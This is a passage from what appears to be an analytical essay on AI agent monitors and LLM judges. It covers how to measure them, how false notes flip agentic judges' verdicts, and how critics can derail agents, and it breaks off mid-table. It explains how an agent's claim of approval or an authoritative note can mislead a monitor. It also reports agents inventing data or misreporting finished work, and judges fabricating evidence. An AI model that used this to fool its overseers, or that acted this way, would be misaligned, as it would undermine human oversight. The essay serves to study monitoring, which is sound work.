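In the example, the monitor could therefore be letting through anywhere from nine to 30 of the 100 harmful actions.

Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 220 harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a team would have to label about 220,000 actions from ordinary use to find that many. Labeling only the actions the monitor approved would be even slower, because only about one in 5,900 of those is harmful.

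Developers therefore take harmful actions from sessions that someone has already flagged, or they write their own. The choice affects the measured miss rate. Auto mode's published rates range from 5.7% on synthetic data leaks to 17% on real overeager actions. In Anthropic's August study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. Auto mode caught 89% of the same commands, a miss rate of 11%. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the differences probably also reflect how hard the cases were. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks doesn't apply to real traffic.

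A general benchmark for judges is not a good substitute for testing a monitor on the agent's own actions. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on preferences and 20th on objective correctness. The human labels also need checking, since even the professional testers in ScopeJudge sometimes disagreed about which actions broke the rules.

### Estimating how often an agent does harm

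A developer may also want to use a monitor's log to estimate how often the agent attempts something harmful. In the example, the monitor blocks 0.48% of actions, almost five times the true rate of 0.1%. The estimate can be corrected if the monitor's error rates are known. Specificity is the share of harmless actions that the monitor lets through, here 99.6%. Then

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

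The unrounded observed rate of 0.4826% gives (0.004826 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

The formula dates from 1978 and is common in medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In one of the paper's examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If this judge marks 30% of a model's answers as correct, the model's corrected score is zero.

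Lee and colleagues also calculate how uncertain the corrected rate is. Let *p* be the observed rate, *b* the corrected rate, *r* recall and *s* specificity. The developer has *n* verdicts from the monitor and has measured its errors on *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful actions. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *b*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* + *s* − 1)².

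In the example, uncertainty about the monitor's recall hardly matters, because *b*² is one in a million, but specificity matters a great deal. Even though Anthropic measured auto mode's false alarms on 10,000 actions, a corrected rate based on that sample would have a 95% range from zero to about 2.5 harmful actions per 1,000. Collecting more verdicts from the monitor wouldn't help. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the corrected rate would be zero.

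Chen, Lu and colleagues prefer a method called prediction-powered inference in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). People label a random sample of the cases, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the observed rate. Chen and colleagues prove that this gives a smaller variance than the 1978 formula in large samples.

Lee and colleagues reply that prediction-powered inference gives wrong results when the labeled cases have a different base rate from the cases in use. This is a serious limitation for monitors, because developers deliberately fill their test sets with harmful actions. The 1978 formula still works with a different base rate, but it assumes that recall and specificity stay the same. Auto mode's miss rates ranged from 5.7% to 17% on different test sets, which makes that assumption doubtful.

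When harm is this rare, it may be better to estimate the rate of harmful actions without the monitor. If people correctly labeled 10,000 random actions, they could estimate the rate to within about 0.6 per 1,000, compared with 1.5 for the corrected log. A version of prediction-powered inference that gives the monitor's verdicts less weight would narrow the range by only about 7%. None of these methods can identify which 83 of the 483 blocked actions were harmful, and the agent has to respond to all 483 refusals before anyone makes the estimate.

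## Does a monitor that investigates for itself escape bias?

A monitor that only reads the agent's record must trust much of it. An agentic judge can use its own tools to run code, query a database or open files before it gives a verdict. A judge that has counted the rows in a table, for example, should be hard to mislead about how many there are.

Early results were encouraging. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had judges check the work of coding agents on 55 tasks with 365 requirements. An agentic judge agreed with the consensus of three human experts 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a plain LLM judge. The experts had disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements before discussing them.

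In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help a judge. They collected 516 records of agents searching the web, changing files and databases, and using office software, and restored the final state of the files, databases and software so that a judge could inspect it. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64 to 77. More rounds of tool use improved the results, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably do so.

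These judges inspect the results of a finished run, so the findings apply most directly to reviews done afterward. A gate decides before the action runs, so it could only look up facts that already exist, such as who owns job abc123.

### One false sentence

Brown and colleagues tested what happens when an agentic judge is told the answer before it investigates. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judged about 980 runs from five datasets: three from AJ-Bench (web research, files and databases), one of terminal tasks and one of software bugs. The judges had the full record and tools for checking the result, and were instructed to investigate before deciding.

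Each judge assessed every run three times, and the majority vote counted as its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with a sentence added to its instructions that contradicted this verdict. If the judge had passed the run, the sentence said that a domain expert had already reviewed it and was confident that the agent had left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the run, the sentence said that the expert was confident that the agent had met all the requirements.

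Brown and colleagues compared the verdicts with answers that didn't depend on any of the judges. Most of these answers came from deterministic checks, such as a project's tests, though Shi and colleagues had used human annotators to label the web research.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Accuracy if every note is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47% |
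| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 51% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 40% matches Opus 4.7's average when each dataset counts equally. Individual results ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen on databases, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts. Opus was the most accurate judge without a note, but a false note made it the least accurate. Sonnet's resistance to false notes may partly reflect a bias toward its own work, because Sonnet 4.6 had also produced the runs in the terminal and software-bug datasets.

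In one run, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and the fields that had to be empty, and looked up some individual customers. It passed the run with a confidence of 0.99.

When given a note that an expert had verified the agent's failure, the judge ran the same kinds of checks and wrote, "The database evidence is clear." It checked the database again to reconcile this with the expert's claim, and again confirmed that the agent had met every requirement. It then failed the run with a confidence of 0.70, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It listed the expert's statement as evidence alongside the 200 rows.

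### Deferring, inventing and stopping early

The database verdict is an example of what Brown and colleagues call over-trust, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it to agree with the note. Over-trust can also be less obvious. In a web-research run, the agent's answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't include a link. The judge accepted the footnote as sufficient when it had no note, but when it was given one, it found the same footnote and failed the run for the missing link.

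In the second failure, hallucination, the judge invents evidence or a requirement to support the note's verdict. One agent had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place, but then concluded that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the official check would cover a different location. Its own tools had already shown that this folder was the one being evaluated.

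The third kind is under-investigation, in which the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. An agent that was supposed to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees had created its own 12-row table and analyzed that. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When a note said the agent had met every requirement, the judge stopped at the 12-row table and gave a score of 95. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up the data but called this a minor concern.

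To find out how common each failure was, Brown and colleagues had three other models compare the judge's runs with and without the note. These models attributed 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's to over-trust. (The paper calls the second judge Opus 4.7 in most places and Opus 4.6 in parts of this analysis.) The smaller judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three kinds. Under-investigation accounted for 11% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals and 23% across all four judges.

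Hallucination is probably rarer than these models' labels suggest. Three people labeled 97 of the reversals without seeing the models' answers, and they classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% (nine reversals) as hallucination. The models had classed 26 of the same 97 as hallucination.

The human labels also weaken the paper's explanation of why judges invent things. The models had found the most hallucination, 33%, in plain pass-or-fail verdicts, and less in open-ended ratings. Brown and colleagues suggest that a judge has to invent something when the facts clearly contradict the note, but can reinterpret the facts when giving an open-ended rating. However, all 97 reversals that people labeled were pass-or-fail verdicts, where invention should have been most common.

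A simpler explanation is that the judge settles on the note's verdict and then looks for reasons. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found a similar pattern in judges without tools. They changed only the labels on pairs of summaries, giving the true source, the wrong source or a meaningless official-looking badge. The judges' explanations shifted to fit the labels.

Judges can also reject good work when nobody has misled them. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, though all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. The paper also cites earlier work in which a judge was too strict because it demanded error handling that the task didn't need. A gate that adds unnecessary requirements would raise false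 alarms, and its explanation would tell the agent to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

### Which notes mislead most

Brown and colleagues varied the note's wording in a separate test with Sonnet 4.6. The judge read records of failed runs and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error they contained. They then measured how many of the unmarked kinds the judge would mark after reading a note. Some of the errors it added may have been real, so the test measures how suggestible the judge was, not how often it was wrong.

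Claims in the notes that the errors were present moved the judge 46% to 65% of the way to marking everything, while requests to check for them moved it 22% to 24%. A claim credited to a domain expert moved it 80% of the way, and a similar claim credited to an earlier LLM judge moved it 38%. Changing "definitely" to "possibly" reduced the effect from 62% to 22%.

The note had the most effect when it appeared in the judge's instructions (77%) and less when it appeared as one of the agent's own messages at the end of the record (43%). An agent's claim that somebody has approved its work would therefore influence the verdict less than the same claim from the developer, but it could still change the outcome. A monitor that never sees the agent's text avoids this risk.

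Even a very weak note seemed to have some effect. After a remark beginning "I only skimmed this quickly", monitors reversed 11% of their correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% after the confident expert's note. Some of those reversals may be noise, even with three votes.

On four of the five datasets, false notes reporting failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes reporting success. The shares were 61% and 34% on the database tasks, and 53% and 14% on web research. The exception was software bugs, where false reports of failure overturned 21% of correct verdicts and false reports of success overturned 36%.

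Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found the opposite pattern when models audited code for security flaws. The models received notes presented as the output of a program that analyzes code. Falsely reporting that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Falsely reporting that a check was missing did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it.

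The two studies used different kinds of notes, which may explain the conflict. Liu and Gao's alarms named a particular check in a short piece of code, so the model could find that check and dismiss the alarm. Brown and colleagues' note said only that some requirements were unmet, and a judge can nearly always find something to doubt in a long list of requirements. Their one exception also involved code, often with tests that the judge could run.

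A safety monitor's task is often closer to Liu and Gao's, because the monitor has to notice that something is missing, such as the user's permission. A false claim that the user has already agreed could therefore cause the monitor to overlook the missing permission.

More investigation doesn't necessarily protect a judge from bias. In Brown and colleagues' main test, the Claude judges reversed more correct verdicts when they took more turns (a correlation of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet), while the smaller models reversed fewer. This doesn't show that investigating caused the reversals, because difficult runs probably take longer to judge, and a judge that has found evidence against the expert may keep working to resolve the conflict, as one did with the database.

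### Warnings and checklists

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. They counted the correct verdicts that a false note overturned and the wrong verdicts that a true note corrected.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that demands evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
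| Instructions distilled from the judge's past failures | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

They emphasize that the warning removed an even larger share of the notes' benefit than of their harm. But a judge with 75% accuracy gives three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. In 100 runs where the note always contradicted the judge, the warning would save about ten correct verdicts and prevent four or five corrections. On these figures, the one-line warning is well worth including.

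Brown and colleagues' instruction may work less well elsewhere, because they wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. Liu and Gao's best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points on the code they used to choose it, but by only about 8 points on new code, and that smaller gain could have been due to chance.

The checklist did little because a judge can list the right evidence and still read it the way the note suggests. Tapwal and colleagues tried a stricter procedure, in which the judge first wrote its own notes on each criterion, with passages from the text as evidence. It then had to score from those notes alone and could not edit them. This made its verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels. A developer could apply the same idea to a monitor by having one model call gather the facts before any call is given an earlier opinion.

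### Should the judge see earlier opinions at all?

Brown and colleagues conclude that a judge should be shown earlier opinions and weigh them against its own evidence. They point to cases where a note containing an earlier opinion led to a better investigation. In one, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favorites, but the website blocked the judge's tools. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but when given a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film.

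Only a third of the corrections came from new checks like this one. In another 38% the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in 29% it deferred to a note that happened to be right. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) likewise found that a hint in the prompt made code judges more accurate when it was right and much less accurate when it was wrong.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for leaving earlier opinions out. GPT-4.1 rechecked 441 labels on commercial messages, and it corrected 22% of the wrong labels when it couldn't see the old label, but only 11% when it could. When the researchers gave it a wrong label for messages it had otherwise judged correctly, it adopted that label 10% of the time.

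A warning to disregard such information removed the average loss of accuracy on those messages. The warning didn't help in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 scored a summary after seeing an earlier low score. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore call leaving irrelevant information out the "direct safeguard". But the labels in their experiments were always wrong and the earlier scores were random, so the experiments couldn't have shown any benefit from seeing a good earlier verdict.

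Liu and Gao's results suggest a compromise. They had a separate model call check each claim in the notes against the code, then showed the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy from 54% to 66%, and it did not lower accuracy when the notes were true. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. In an earlier comparison, removing the contradicted claims helped about half as much as showing them.

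This works only for claims that somebody can check. For example, a monitor can use "Job abc123 belongs to another user" as a lead. "An expert has found this run unsatisfactory" gives the monitor nothing to look up, so there is little reason to include it.

A gate can't ignore every statement from an authority, though, because the user's approval is one. A warning to distrust earlier decisions could make the gate block an action that the user had just allowed.

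### Passing a verdict to the next reviewer

Many pipelines pass one reviewer's verdict to another, as when a cheap model screens every run and a stronger model examines the suspicious ones. The overseer in the self-improving coding agent also writes notes for its own next call. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists exchanging critiques with another judge among the checks an agentic judge can make, but a critique exposes the judge to an earlier opinion.

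Brown and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how sharing the first reviewer's verdict affects the second reviewer's accuracy. Suppose that the two reviewers make independent errors and that the second is Opus 4.7. When the first reviewer is wrong, Opus gets the right answer 76% of the time if it doesn't know the verdict, and 47% if it is told the verdict is an expert's confident finding. When the first reviewer is right, hearing the verdict raises Opus's accuracy from 76% to about 92%. Sharing the verdict therefore improves Opus's overall accuracy if the first reviewer is right more than about 66% of the time.

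That calculation assumes that a note agreeing with Opus has no effect. The loss would probably be smaller if the pipeline attributed the verdict to another model, since notes attributed to a model influenced Sonnet much less than notes attributed to an expert.

Still, a second reviewer meant to catch the first one's mistakes should decide before it sees the first verdict. The software can then compare the two verdicts and look more closely at cases where they disagree. Auto mode's second stage comes close to this because it rereads the same material with a different final instruction and isn't given an explanation of the first stage's decision.

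Factual errors also become harder to catch as they move through a pipeline. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed invented figures through four stages of financial analysis. In one example, the first stage gave a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the second turned this into "an 8.3% YoY increase". GPT-4o detected 72% of the invented facts at the first stage and 51% at the fourth. Adding a check at the end of the pipeline reduced the share that survived only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%, because the original claim was no longer present by then. A reviewer that passes on its findings should therefore include the evidence behind them, such as the query that counted the 200 rows, so that the next reviewer can run it again.

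## What happens to the agent when its only monitor is wrong?

An agent usually gets only a refusal or a short message from its monitor and has to choose its next action on that basis. It usually can't ask for the evidence and check it, as a reviewer could with a colleague's verdict. If the agent has only one monitor, nothing corrects a wrong message before the agent acts on it.

### Three mistakes over the same branches

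In the branch example, suppose the user does mean the remote branches, but the gate refuses the deletion. The agent might ask the user, which takes a minute, or it might delete the local copies instead and report that the cleanup is finished. The refusal also stays in the agent's context, so the agent may avoid the server for the rest of the run, even for actions that the gate would have allowed.

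A parallel observer can also mislead the agent through the text it adds. Suppose it invents a warning that a colleague is still using one of the branches. The agent keeps the branch and writes in its summary that the branch is in active use. Even if the observer's message was labeled advisory, the summary omits that label, so the user, or an agent that picks up the work the next day, will assume the first agent found this out itself.

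Suppose the user meant only the local branches, but the gate approves the remote deletion. The agent may take the successful result to mean that the remote branches were part of the job and go on to the next batch. A gate that reads past actions may then treat the first deletion as a precedent.

Misses can also build up through retries. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a verifier can be reliable on isolated queries and still accumulate false acceptances when the model it checks keeps adapting to its verdicts. Even an agent that is only trying to finish the job will try different commands after each refusal, and the one that gets through may be the one the monitor misjudged.

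### One misreading, twenty times

If a monitor gets 10% of its verdicts wrong and judges 20 similar actions, it will make two mistakes on average, but how they are distributed depends on what causes them.

If the errors are independent, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of ten or more is

∑ₖ₌₁₀²⁰ C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000007,

or about seven in a million. Now suppose the monitor has a 10% chance of misreading the one rule that covers all 20 actions, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its error rate is still 10%, but one time in ten it gets every action wrong.

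| 20 similar actions, 10% error rate | Independent errors | One shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one mistake | 88% | 10% |
| Chance of ten or more mistakes | 0.0007% | 10% |

Real monitors probably fall somewhere between the two. If *n* is the number of actions, *e* the error rate and ρ the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the number of mistakes is

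*n* *e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With independent errors (ρ = 0), the standard deviation here is 1.3 mistakes. A correlation of only 0.2 raises it to 2.9, and a fully shared error (ρ = 1) raises it to 6.

Whether a shared error is worse than scattered ones depends on the kind of harm. If the agent holds a secret and one leak does as much damage as twenty, the user is better off with the monitor whose errors are shared, which fails in 10% of runs, than with the one whose errors are scattered, which fails in 88%. The shared error is worse for false refusals and for harm that adds up, such as deleted branches. An agent can work around two scattered refusals, but twenty refusals of the same kind of command will probably end the task.

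Some verifiers err more in one direction than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of models that check answers during training, cites a verifier that wrongly accepted 33.6% of the time on a set of math problems and wrongly rejected 16.2% of the time. Another model in the review leaned the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones. Errors that lean one way don't necessarily share a cause. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies errors with a common cause, such as a verifier rejecting every correct answer written in a particular format. A gate with this kind of flaw might refuse every command that contains a certain option. A false note in the monitor's instructions, like the ones Brown and colleagues tested, could also distort all of its verdicts.

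The two monitors in the table will score about the same on an ordinary test set, because both are right 90% of the time on actions drawn from many unrelated sessions. To tell them apart, a developer would have to test them on groups of similar actions and see whether the mistakes cluster.

If the monitor's errors are independent, a long run is likely to include at least one. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent with 500 reviewed actions would have about an 87% chance of at least one false refusal (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰). On average, it would get two. Anthropic's view that repeated refusals usually come from a missing fact suggests that some errors in a run share a cause. In that case, fewer runs would be affected, but each affected run would have more false refusals.

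### Agents that believed false criticism

The damage a false message does depends on whether the agent accepts it. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) had a judge tell models that their answers looked wrong, without giving any reason. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after one round, although it was instructed to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell less, from 98% to 93%.

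Invented evidence was more persuasive than bare criticism. When the judge cited nonexistent studies and statistics, Qwen-2.5-32B's score fell from 89.6% to 68.0%, compared with a drop of about six points after criticism alone. A monitor that explains its verdicts could do more damage when it is wrong than one that only rejects the agent's work. However, these models are old and Ming and colleagues told the judge to mislead them, so we can't infer much from the size of the drops about a current agent with an honest monitor.

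*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) looked at feedback over longer stretches, comparing tool-using agents that received clean feedback, misleading feedback or none. Agents did worse with persistently misleading feedback than with no feedback. But they could recover if they later received clean evidence, so an isolated false observation was much less dangerous than repeated ones. The feedback in this study came from tools. If agents respond to monitors in the same way, they should usually recover from a random false warning, and a biased monitor that repeats its mistake should be the greater risk.

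In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), one model edited code that produces drawings, and a second model looked at the drawings and wrote feedback. When the feedback was wrong, the second model had usually hallucinated something in the drawing or misunderstood the instruction. The editing model sometimes ignored feedback and left the code unchanged, even when the feedback was right. Ignoring some feedback reduces the harm from a monitor's mistakes, but also the benefit of its correct feedback.

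### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a supervising model's effect most directly, in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to read an agent's run so far and estimate the probability that it would fail. On tasks it hadn't seen, this critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means that it rated a random step from a failing run as riskier than a random step from a successful run about 94% of the time.

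The critic intervened when it estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, up to three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tried two kinds of intervention. In a rollback, the software restored the state from before the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In a warning, the action stood, but the agent received a message predicting failure and asking it to reconsider. They tested each kind with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted to be less overconfident, for a total of four variants.

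The agents ran on three models and three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GAIA has assistant tasks that involve web use and other tools, and ALFWorld has household chores in a text simulation. The table gives each agent's success rate without the critic and with whichever variant did best, so the comparison favors the critic.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
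|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, the critic lowered MiniMax's score by at least 25.5 percentage points, far too much to be due to chance, and lowered GLM's by almost nothing. The only clear gain was Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where it failed 94% of the time without the critic. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for that gain and call it directional evidence. If that value is uncorrected, it is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold that their correction for four comparisons would require.

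### Rescued runs and ruined runs

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, and it can ruin one that would have succeeded. Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks twice, once without the critic and once with it. Without the critic, it fails *F* tasks and succeeds at *S*. With the critic, *C* of the failures become successes and *B* of the successes become failures. Three rates describe this:

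*p* = *F*/*N*, the failure rate without intervention,

*r* = *C*/*F*, the recovery rate,

*d* = *B*/*S*, the disruption rate.

The number of successes changes by *C* − *B*. Since *C* = *rpN* and *B* = *d*(1 − *p*)*N*, dividing by *N* gives

change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

The critic helps if *pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*, or equivalently if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

For Qwen on ALFWorld, Vasudev and colleagues estimated a failure rate without the critic of *p* = 0.89, a recovery rate of *r* = 0.12 and a disruption rate of *d* = 0.56. Out of 100 tasks, the agent alone would fail 89. The critic would rescue about 10.7 of those and ruin about 6.2 of the 11 that would have succeeded. Although the critic ruins more than half of the runs that were going well, there are so few of them that it still produces a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points.

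If the same critic monitored a better agent with a failure rate of 40%, it would rescue 4.8 of every 100 tasks and ruin 33.6, lowering the success rate by about 29 points. With these values of *r* and *d*, the critic raises the success rate only if the agent alone fails more than 82% of the time.

The paper also uses a shorthand, *d*/*r* < 1, and reports that it held wherever the critic helped on ALFWorld, but with the rates above, *d*/*r* is 4.7. The shorthand seems to confuse rates with counts, since the critic rescued more tasks than it ruined. Vasudev and colleagues advise developers to avoid intervening when *d*/*r* > 1, which would have ruled out the one setting where their critic clearly seemed to help, whereas the full condition gives the right answer.

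The formula matches the result by definition when someone measures all three rates on the same tasks, so it is a prediction only when a developer applies those rates to new tasks.

### A trial on 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues propose that, before deploying a monitor that intervenes, a developer run the agent on about 50 tasks with and without the monitor, estimate the three rates, and deploy it only if *p* is comfortably above the threshold.

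The ALFWorld rates came from such a pilot, which correctly predicted a gain on the full benchmark but overestimated its size. Qwen failed 94% of the full set. With that failure rate and the pilot's *r* and *d*, the formula gives an improvement of about eight points, but the best variant improved by 2.8.

Fifty tasks give only rough estimates, especially of *d* when the agent rarely succeeds. The pilot's rates fit 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times, and the critic ruined nine of those successes and rescued 16 failures. Even if each of those 25 changes were equally likely to be a rescue or a ruined success, at least 16 of the 25 would be rescues about 11% of the time. A pilot of this size is much better at detecting a large drop in success. A fall of 26 points would be obvious, because it means 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks.

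### How the successful runs went wrong

In every ruined run, the agent would have succeeded on its own within its first step or two. In one case, an agent had to name the star of the TV series "Roseanne" who appears in "Scream 2". It had the right answer immediately, but the critic objected, so the agent started a search. The critic objected to the search too, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

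In explaining why the critic did harm, Vasudev and colleagues emphasize the agent's bad reaction to being corrected more than the critic's errors. They compared the critic with a rule that intervened equally often but at random. Qwen scored 57% when left alone, 51% with the critic and 49% with the random rule, so most of the harm seems to have come from interrupting the agent at all. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one.

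But the critic also raised many false alarms, despite its AUROC of 0.94. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, it intervened at least three times in 78 of Qwen's runs. Only 46 of the 100 runs failed, so at least 32 successful runs had three or more interventions. A critic can rank risky steps above safe ones and still put far too many safe steps above the threshold for intervening. The AUROC was also based on 1,372 samples from just 21 tasks.

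Vasudev and colleagues recommend banning interventions in the first two steps, which they say would avoid part of the harm. On HotPotQA, intervening only after step 5 limited Qwen's loss to four points. On ALFWorld, Qwen gained nothing from late-only warnings and scored slightly lower with late-only rollbacks than with no critic. A rule against early interventions can therefore protect a capable agent but remove the benefit for a weak one.

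A better explanation didn't reliably help either. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the stock warning with an explanation that fitted the situation, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic. MiniMax's score fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### The ceiling for a perfect critic

A critic that never interrupted a successful run would have *d* = 0, and the formula would reduce to *pr*. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this upper limit on HotPotQA by counting only the interventions in runs that would otherwise have failed. The estimated gains in success rate were 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. These gains are small because even a correct warning rarely turned a failing run into a successful one.

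Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have gained more, between 6.7 and 11 points. If neither run used a critic, Qwen's gain of 11 points implies that about 19% of its successes would have failed on a second attempt, and about 26% of its failures would have succeeded. Pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, the paper's disruption and recovery rates for Qwen are 22% and 17%. Much of what looks like disruption and recovery in this agent could be ordinary variation between runs. That variation doesn't explain MiniMax's fall, because chance alone should produce about as many new successes as new failures.

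### When to interrupt

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, separates these effects more carefully. Li, Duan and colleagues took 1,864 agent runs, returned to each step before the last, inserted one of four kinds of correction and let the agent finish, producing about 82,000 alternative endings. The corrections included reflection by the agent's own model, the next action from a stronger model, and feedback from a critic that had checked the work in a copy of the environment.

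In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, every kind of correction did some harm when given at a random step of a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Depending on the kind, corrections caused up to 14% of these runs to fail for an agent built on Gemma, and up to 32% for one built on Qwen. Correcting every run once lowered the Qwen agent's overall score in AppWorld by 9.9 points but raised its score in ALFWorld from 52.5% to 69.0%.

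Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on these endings to learn where a correction had helped, instead of where the agent had failed. They also capped the share of successful runs it could disturb at between 5% and 30%. The agent did better with the monitor than without it in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. When the monitor could roll back finished runs, it raised the Qwen agent's success in ALFWorld by 26 points, so the low ceiling on HotPotQA doesn't apply everywhere. This monitor uses the agent's uncertainty about its own words and is not an LLM judge. It also needs thousands of reruns for each new kind of task, which isn't possible when the agent's actions can't be undone.

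Knowing that an agent will fail doesn't settle what to do about it. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked at ALFWorld runs with a predicted failure risk above 70%. The best choice was to hand the task to an expert in 46% of cases. In another 48%, the expert couldn't complete the task either, so the best choice was to quit. They also ran a live test on 300 tasks, in which GPT-5.4 could take over from a weaker agent. A monitor trained on the results of handoffs handed over 35% of tasks, compared with 48% for one that reacted to the risk of failure, and more tasks succeeded (45% compared with 37%).

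Interrupting an agent can also be a mistake when the monitor has correctly identified an error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made on websites and in desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In those cases, an accurate warning would have been unnecessary and might have derailed the agent. Waiting for the agent to correct itself is reasonable when an error only wastes clicks, but a gate has to block an action like deleting a colleague's files before it happens.

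A monitor's mistakes do less harm when most of the agent's runs would fail anyway. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor for a small coding agent whose output was correct only 18% of the time. The monitor had a false-positive rate of 13.64%, but it cut token use by about a third and raised the share of correct output to 22%.

### The Cognitive Companion

Whether a monitor helps may also depend on the kind of task. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) built a parallel observer that checks an agent after every second step. It reads the three latest steps, classifies the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck, and can add a sentence of guidance to the agent's context. The agent and the observer used the same small model, Gemma 4 E4B. In an early trial on the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), the observer reduced repetition by 52% to 62% and added about 11% to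 the running time.

The main experiment had six tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. Khan and Khan measured the observer's effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference in average quality divided by the standard deviation, so a positive number means the observer helped.

| Task | Kind of task | Effect of the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Prone to loops | +0.71 |
| Ship of Theseus | Prone to loops | −0.82 |
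| Startup design | Open-ended | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | Open-ended | +0.43 |
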